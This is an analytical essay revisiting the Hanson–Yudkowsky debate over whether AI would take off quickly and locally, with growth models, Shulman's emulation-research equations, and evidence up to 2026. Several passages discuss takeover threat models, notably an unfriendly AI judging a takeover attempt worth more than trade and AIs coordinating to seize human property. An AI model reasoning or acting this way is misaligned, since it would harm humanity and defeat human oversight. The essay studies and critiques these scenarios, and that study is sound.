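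Hanson's appeal to well-tested concepts is weaker than it sounds because his forecast depends on the jumps between growth eras. Economists have plenty of data on growth within the industrial era, but Hanson admitted that nobody knew precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution arose. Yudkowsky's method has a different weakness. It gives good reason to think that faster minds would speed up progress, but Hanson agreed with that. They disagreed about how large and how local the speedup would be, and Yudkowsky said that he could not get numbers such as doubling times from his theory.

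### Testing Yudkowsky's theory against history

Hanson tried to draw a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's idea of a protected level, the part of an improving process that normally stays fixed. He reasoned that if changes at that level matter most, natural selection and human culture should have brought the greatest accelerations, with smaller ones from cells, sex, writing and science, and the smallest from other innovations.

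Hanson used a list of five main events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5), single cells with a nucleus (1.8), sexual reproduction in such cells (1.1) and many-celled animals (0.6). He counted perhaps two of the five as changes to the protected level. The beginning of human culture hardly shows up beside them. He admitted that fossils are poor evidence, but he thought the recent past supported the theory no better. Humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to need the first jump to be by far the largest. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. Scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places without causing an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry needed networks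 of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

Yudkowsky answered in two posts on 21 November. He said he had never thought of deriving such predictions, and he objected to measuring progress by population or output. He was interested in how fast a process finds better designs. In his example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and as it replaced the old kind, the number of wolves would fall. He expected sex to help new adaptations spread faster and to let a species maintain more genetic information, but he said neither effect had to appear as a burst in the fossil record.

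He also argued that changes outside the protected level could be large. The speed of a search depends on how many good options lie nearby, what resources are available and how efficiently the search uses those resources. Farming barely changed human brains, but it increased their number about a hundredfold and eventually fed specialists, some of whom invented writing. Changes to the protected level are rare, so most big events in history have other causes.

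This answers Hanson's test but removes much of the historical support for Yudkowsky's theory. If big jumps happen without changes to the protected level, and such changes need not produce visible jumps, the record can't show that the next change will produce one. When Hanson asked what other data he had, Yudkowsky replied that rough questions, such as whether progress would fall within the narrow range that people could follow, can be answered with less data than it takes to estimate a doubling time. That is true of some rough questions, but this one depends on the width of that range, which is itself a quantity.

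### "Emulations Go Foom"

Hanson's forecast required a technology that could speed up the whole economy. Manufacturing made up less than a tenth of US output, so even factories that cost nothing to run would not speed it up enough. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages. If computers could do nearly all human work, firms could make new workers as fast as they needed them, instead of waiting for people to grow up and finish their education. The cost of those workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would put more effort into improving computers. Hanson thought ems were the most likely way for computers to do this work, and on 22 November 2008 he described how they might arrive.

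Hanson expected investors to ignore brain emulations, or "ems", for a long time. A 1% chance of making ems might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but nobody able to direct that much money would believe the people asking for it. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. Most would run out of money within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. When one project produced an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, investors would put large sums into its rivals. Because Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

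The first ems would probably cost more than the people they copied. The project would try to simplify the emulation, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected the cost to fall by several factors of ten quite easily and then more slowly, with most of the savings coming from many small improvements. When an em became clearly cheaper than a skilled human worker, some project would start selling, even at the risk of leaking its methods. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. Ems would then work on better ems and chips, and the economy would settle into a faster growth mode.

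Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make an em a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and he argued that anyone who understood it that well could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably copy the brain in far more detail than necessary, so much of that detail could be removed. Hanson's answer is plausible for the early savings, but Yudkowsky's objection becomes stronger with each further tenfold reduction in cost.

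### Shulman's model

Carl Shulman replied the same day with "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". He argued that once an em costs less than an engineer's wage, the leading project can use ems as its own researchers. It would no longer have to find and train experts, and only its hardware would limit its workforce. A government could give such a project a large share of the country's server farms and have millions of researchers at once.

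Shulman described this with three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years spent so far on improving em design; *h*, the amount of hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Past research makes ems more efficient, so *e* depends on *s*. Each year the project adds as many researcher-years as it has researchers:

ds/dt = h·e(s)

He argued that steady doubling would require a very specific relation between *e* and *s*, and a different one for each amount of hardware. Improvement would become very slow with much less hardware and accelerate explosively with ten times more.

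Shulman did not choose a formula for *e*, but a simple one shows how the model behaves. As an illustration, let e = c·sᵃ, where c is a constant and a measures how strongly past research improves efficiency. If research starts at s₀, the solutions are:

- For a < 1, s^(1−a) = s₀^(1−a) + (1 − a)·hct. Research keeps growing, but more slowly than an exponential.
- For a = 1, s = s₀·exp(hct). Research doubles at a steady rate.
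- For a > 1, research becomes infinite after a time of 1/[(a − 1)·hc·s₀^(a−1)].

In each solution, h appears only in the product ht. Ten times as much hardware therefore produces the same curve ten times as fast, and whether the curve levels off or explodes depends only on a. Shulman's claim about hardware is wrong as he stated it. Steady doubling requires e to be proportional to s, however much hardware there is. Adding hardware shortens the doubling time but doesn't turn steady growth into an explosion.

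His practical worry still holds after this correction. Suppose a project has already spent 10,000 researcher-years and has enough hardware for 1,000 ems, and then gets a thousand times as much hardware.

| a | First two doublings of s, starting with 1,000 ems | The same, starting with a million ems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years, then 11.7 years | 3.0 days, then 4.3 days |
| 1 | 6.9 years each | 2.5 days each |
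| 2 | 5 years, then 2.5 years (infinite after 10 years) | 1.8 days, then 22 hours (infinite after 3.7 days) |

Even with a = 0.5, where each doubling takes longer than the last, one year of work would make the larger project's ems about 50 times as efficient, while the smaller project's ems would improve by 5%. A one-year lead, which Hanson considered short, could be very long for a project staffed by a million ems.

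The model overstates how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel. It treats a million researchers working for a day as equal to about 2,700 working for a year, although the million would often repeat one another's work or wait for the same experiments. The value of a is also unknown. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate for the productivity of the whole US economy that corresponds roughly to a = 0.32. Software might behave quite differently, but at that value a project with fixed hardware would slow down. The paper gets explosive growth from similar returns to research by also letting the economy reinvest its output in more machines. This is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy speeding up than to Shulman's single project.

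### Who gets the cheap researchers?

Hanson's objection to Shulman was about opportunity cost. If an em costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100 for it, a firm that uses the em for its own research gives up the $100, so the research really costs $100 an hour. Hanson argued that being good at making ems brings wealth but doesn't make a firm any better at finding the next improvement, since anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky thought that the leader would still get its ems "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would combine into huge cooperatives to get it, whereas in practice large conglomerates usually do better when split up. James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

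Shulman answered that the leader could not sell ems freely and keep its advantage. Other firms might copy the design, competition would drive the price down, and a monopoly worth a fortune would be gone. Even a firm that cared only about profit might therefore do better to keep its ems at home for a while and improve them. (He also thought it absurd to expect a government to leave such a firm alone.)

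Hanson was right to count lost rent as the cost of the leader keeping its ems for its own research, but this does not settle whether the leader would pull ahead. If it rented them out, rivals could hire the same researchers at the same price, so keeping them also denies rivals their work. The choice depends on how much more a better design would earn later, and the faster ems improve their own design, the stronger the case for keeping them.

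### Neural networks before ems, and growth in 2026

The AI systems that write software and help with AI research in 2026 are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, not the brain emulations Hanson forecast. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Yudkowsky's guess that direct coding would come first was closer, but programmers did not write these systems' abilities by hand.

Hanson's growth forecast could come true without ems. He wrote in 2008 that it required only machines that could do most important mental tasks as well as people. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same case for AI in general. In one of their models, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if an AI that replaces a worker costs $15,000 and people save a fifth of output. They give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century, and say that regulation and shortages of energy and land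 are among the things that could prevent it.

The change might be less sudden with neural networks than with ems. Hanson compared automation to a rising sea. Ems would be about as good as people at most tasks, so their arrival would be like the water reaching a wide plateau and flooding it all at once. Neural networks are much better at some tasks than at others, so they may take over work in stages, and the tasks they still can't do would hold back the rest.

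Official figures so far show no new growth mode. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, Hou (2026) reports in Yicai's *IMF: Global Growth Lowered to 3.1%*. At 3.1% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. The IMF thinks AI has so far helped growth by increasing demand for equipment, and that its effect on productivity remains to be seen.

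These figures are a problem for the curve Hanson preferred in 2000, which had the industrial mode overtaking the older one in 2020. The growth rate should then have been halfway between those of the two modes, at 5.7% a year and rising, which is a doubling time of about 12.5 years. Actual growth is little more than half of that. If industry is not heading for a six-year doubling time, the next jump starts from a doubling time of 15 years or more, and the forecast doubling time after the jump becomes three weeks to three months or longer.

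They are much weaker evidence against a jump as such. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the change within a century or so and thought it would take less than five years. In his example from 2004, growth still looks normal two years before it reaches 14%. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with a jump that starts in 2027. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast, since an AI that improved itself within weeks could overtake the economy before any statistical office published that quarter's figures.

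## One project or many: would the gains stay local?

Both men expected very fast change, so they mainly disagreed about whether one project could keep the gains to itself. Hanson wrote in "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008, that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

### How past winners got ahead

Hanson thought that some past jumps had been much more unequal than others because their innovations were harder to copy. Humans displaced other apes because genetic innovations could not cross from one species to another. People could copy farming and industry from their neighbours, and many more groups shared the gains. In "Foom Debate, Again", Hanson added that the gains had become more equal over the three jumps, mainly, he thought, because ways of sharing innovations had improved. Three jumps are a short trend, and it would reverse if those left behind could not copy AI's improvements,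 just as other apes could not copy human genes.

In "Friendliness Factors," Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. A lead grows when early wins bring resources that help with later ones, when a valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when competitors need one another's products, since a winner's suppliers then gain too. It also shrinks when information leaks, especially if shared standards make the leaked information easy to use.

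Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added other factors, including how fast a competitor can turn its output into input. He also pointed out that rivals can all use the same good design, but an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs out of them. The two men therefore disagreed more about how strong each factor would be for AI than about which factors mattered.

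Leaks might not be enough to keep projects close if progress is fast. Suppose two projects improve along the same path, one a year behind the other. If ability doubles every 15 years, the leader is about 5% ahead. If it doubles every month, as the economy might in Hanson's own forecast, the leader has 2¹² = 4,096 times the follower's ability. Copying would have to speed up about as much as innovation to keep the projects close. It might well, because AIs or ems could do the copying too.

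### Trade and shared standards

Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow the world mainly because modern producers depend on one another. On 27 November he posted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky is economic self-sufficiency). He argued that futurists imagine a future resembling the self-sufficient tribes of our ancestors. For instance, they imagine independent colonies in space, although hardly anyone wants colonies in Antarctica or under the sea, which would be easier to build. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far ahead.

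Yudkowsky replied that sending information costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own processors rather than sending them to specialized machines elsewhere. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example fits less well now, because most people who use AI in 2026 send their requests to distant data centres full of specialized chips.

They also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they learn. Yudkowsky argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it in what amounts to a different language. Researchers in 2008 rarely imported what another system had learned, because their own system could more easily relearn it from examples. In "Shared AI Wins" Hanson answered that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, and then settle on a few standards.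 He thought academics had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would.

Developers can get around this barrier with *distillation*, which means training one language model on another's outputs. The two models may store their knowledge in quite different ways, but both can read and write text, so this training gives one model part of what the other has learned. Yudkowsky was right that AIs would not share an internal language, but a shared one has proved less necessary for transferring knowledge than he expected.

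His argument is stronger for human brains, which can't install an AI's improvements at all without very advanced technology. Even if many AIs traded with one another and advanced together, they could agree to take everything from humans. Yudkowsky thought it would be easy for them to coordinate against people who were "statue-slow, defenseless" and contributed nothing. Hanson disagreed, because AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep peace among themselves, and an attack on humans would threaten those institutions. But societies have often protected some people's property while seizing other people's land or enslaving them. Hanson would need to explain why AIs could not similarly protect their own property rights while denying them to humans.

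### Systems that make their own inputs

In "Total Nano Domination", posted the same day as "Dreams of Autarky", Yudkowsky described how a group might escape the dependence on outside technology that had held Engelbart back. With molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, a group could do much more of the work itself. A molecular factory could make its own spare parts from its surroundings and solar cells for power.

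He said that a modern computer sent back in time to 1950 would probably not let its owner take over the world, since nobody could build the chip factories needed to make more. A molecular factory sent back with a library of designs might, because it could make more factories.

Yudkowsky didn't think that the first group to build self-copying machines would automatically win. By one estimate, such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but their owner would still need weapons or some other means of control. He was also willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually, with machines able to make 25% of themselves, then 50%, then 90%, so that no country would suddenly have a complete system that nobody else had.

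His example became more worrying when he added ems running on molecular computers at 10,000 times human speed. Suppose one state discovers how to make its ems think 50% faster, 50 minutes before anyone else:

50 minutes × 10,000 = 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days

During those 50 minutes, the rivals' ems do nearly a year of thinking and the leader's do almost a year and a half. Yudkowsky supposed that the leader uses the extra half-year to find two more improvements of 50%. Its ems then run 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times as fast as those of a rival that has found none.

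In another version, the leader is a day ahead. Its ems reach 100,000 times human speed after an hour and a million times after two. Even if they improved no further, the remaining 22 hours would give them about 2,500 years of thought. They would get less than 2,500 years of research done, though, if they had to wait for experiments that ran at ordinary speed.

Yudkowsky said he did not really believe in this scenario. He used it to show that races become less stable as competitors do more of their own manufacturing and research. The danger also depends on whether fast computers arrive before the first working ems. If computers were still so slow that those ems ran at a hundredth of human speed, the ems would give their owner no special advantage.

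Two days later, Hanson accepted much the same condition. If computers were the last thing needed to make ems cheap, ems would replace human workers gradually. If computers were already cheap enough when one group made the final breakthrough in modelling the brain, that group "could gain enormous wealth". The debate would have gone better if Hanson and Yudkowsky had built on this, because people can observe whether hardware or knowledge is holding a technology back.

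### Total war and the three cases

Hanson worried that talk of a single winner could help create one. In "Total Tech Wars", on 29 November, he wrote that any conflict becomes a total war if a large enough group believes it is one. People who think their rivals will accept only complete victory stop cooperating, tolerate little dissent and put everything into winning. Hanson pointed to the many wasteful government projects that people had justified as necessary to win a technological race. He asked Yudkowsky to explain why AI was more likely than other big technologies to end this way.

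Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "total war" because he had never used it and because he thought a project could gain the power to dominate without fighting anyone. In the comments, he distinguished three kinds of technology by whether sharing would stop one participant from pulling ahead.

| How the technology advances | If participants share their advances | If they withhold them |
|---|---|---|
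| Smoothly | Nobody can dominate. | Nobody can dominate. |
| Steeply, so that a lead builds on itself | Nobody can dominate. | The leader can dominate. |
| With sudden jumps, or in ways that are hard to share | One participant can still dominate. | One participant can dominate. |

Hanson's warning applies to steep technologies, where each side keeps secrets because it fears its rival will, and so both get the result they feared. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep but that AI would advance in sudden jumps. An AI project might share everything until it made a discovery too large for the others to match in time. It could also leave the group, follow what the others published and add its own private results.

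He then supposed that an unfriendly AI with a decisive lead would value trading with humanity at 10 units and taking over the universe at 1,000. If a failed takeover were worth nothing, an attempt would be worth more on average than trading whenever its chance of success was above 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison depends on the decisive lead that Hanson disputed. Hanson worried that projects announcing plans to take over the world could provoke a serious conflict even if they had no chance of succeeding.

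Hanson opened his post by quoting a similar argument about ems from Carl Shulman. Shulman imagined a state that was ahead in em technology and copied only people loyal to its cause. The copies could watch one another for signs of betrayal and together disarm the world's dictatorships. He also argued that Hanson's peaceful em economy depended on the same kind of control. If ems were obedient enough to let biological humans keep their wealth, a government could use equally obedient ems to take over the world.

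Shulman showed that loyal copies would remove one of the usual limits on a dictatorship, the difficulty of finding enough people to trust. But his second argument works only if humans keep their property because ems obey them. Hanson expected ems to respect human property because ems and humans would benefit from the same laws, just as people respect one another's property now.

### A few insights or a vast store of knowledge

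Whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps depends largely on its *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes from a few large insights. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small features that developers can add or exchange. If architecture matters most, one team might find an insight that puts it far ahead, but AI companies can buy, copy and accumulate content together if that matters more.

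Hanson's favourite example of content was Cyc, Lenat's store of everyday knowledge. Lenat had concluded that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. His team planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson argued that anyone who admired Lenat's EURISKO as much as Yudkowsky did should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

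Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, whereas Cyc would lose nearly everything except perhaps some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that people also couldn't hold a conversation if someone replaced all their words with random symbols. This is a fair objection to the test, but people could still cook dinner or find their way home, and Cyc had no such abilities.

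In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because people wanted to be near one another, yet nobody fully understood how the city worked. He saw no reason to expect a brilliant theory of cities that would let one new city overtake all the others. A city works well because people have got thousands of details right, and he expected minds to improve in the same way.

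He also tried to estimate how many insights a foom would need. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million, which he considered "nowhere near enough". Whether it is enough depends on the project's starting capacity. A project with a millionth of the world's capacity would match the rest of the world after twenty such insights, and one with a thousandth would need only ten. Hanson's objection is much stronger for the small, unnoticed project he had in mind than for a large AI company.

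Language models have since shown that both men were partly wrong. Their developers train a general-purpose neural network on enormous amounts of text, and it learns much of what Cyc's staff tried to enter by hand. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit a large part of what humans already know, and the training text provides this. Yudkowsky was right to expect more from learning than from hand-coded facts, but in 2008 he emphatically rejected neural networks. The basic design of these models and most of the public text have spread beyond any one project, so the success of learning over Cyc's approach does not support the case for a local takeoff.

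### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the two men argued about AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It learned without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It ran on four of Google's specialized AI chips and used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side. He argued that DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and the program had improved, and that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying components from a large market of specialized suppliers. He added that such rapid progress had not even required an AI to improve itself, and that he would have lost money betting against it.

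Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, like a method for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Programmers have many such tools, but solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He doubted that finding one more tool, or even the last one needed, would let a team overtake the world. His question was whether one system could outgrow everyone else across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy.

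AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a better learning method can make a large store of human knowledge unnecessary, at least where a computer can play millions of games by exact rules. But it gives little reason to think that the inventor can keep others from using the method. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a program that used DeepMind's published methods, beat top professionals and was available for anyone to download.

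In 2021 Yudkowsky went further, writing that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He was surprised by how little complexity the architecture needed and how much it helped to add computing power. This also made him think it more plausible that AI could remain for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence before a foom began. The success of simpler architectures supports his view that a simple design could learn many things. But if progress depends on buying more computing power, a small team in a basement is less likely to win, and any rival with enough money can follow the leader.

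### Leads and copying in 2026

As of the end of 2026, no project has pulled decisively ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models close to one another in public rankings, and the best openly released models are some months behind. Hanson's forecast that information would leak has held up well. Anyone with suitable computers can run and modify an open model, and distillation lets followers learn from models whose inner workings are secret, though it doesn't give them everything the leader knows.

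Public rankings may understate the lead, however, because the top companies have stronger models that they have not released, and rivals cannot train on the outputs of models they cannot access. A rival that copies a method also needs data centres to use it, and a few companies own much of the necessary computing power. This excludes most competitors, though several companies can still compete. Even the largest companies depend on outside suppliers for chips and electricity, so none is close to the self-supplying project that Yudkowsky described.

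A lead of a few months matters little while people do most of the research. If AIs took over the research and worked at 100 times human speed, a three-month lead would give the leader's AIs the equivalent of 25 years of human thinking before the followers reached the same point. So the closeness of today's race is better evidence about AI built mainly by people than about AI built by AI.

For now, AI looks most like the steep technology in Yudkowsky's table. Published methods and open models help followers keep up, but the leaders can widen the gap by withholding their best work. Hanson's warning matters most here, because each company has more reason to keep secrets if it expects the others to.

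Neither man has abandoned his basic view. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* summarizes his argument that, if progress is not especially lumpy and nobody knows how much research remains, there is good reason to think human-level AI is more than five years away. In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects the next great jump in growth within "the next few centuries" and attributes steady growth to innovations that are tiny compared to the world economy. He now expects the transition to last about a decade and the economy then to double every few months or faster. This is slower than his 2008 forecast of a change within a few years and a doubling every week to month. His posts on Overcoming Bias from mid-September to late October 2026 are mostly about culture and morality. The title of one, "Don't Other AIs", repeats his complaint that people who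 fear AI treat it as an alien "other".

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky wrote with five others, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It again uses AlphaGo Zero as an example.

The researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of local takeoff that does not depend on today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that a much more powerful kind of AI that needs much less computing power will appear suddenly in an unprepared world. If he is right, having the most data centres might give today's leaders little protection, and a small team could matter, which Hanson found very implausible. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits. He gives only a few examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier,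 including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.
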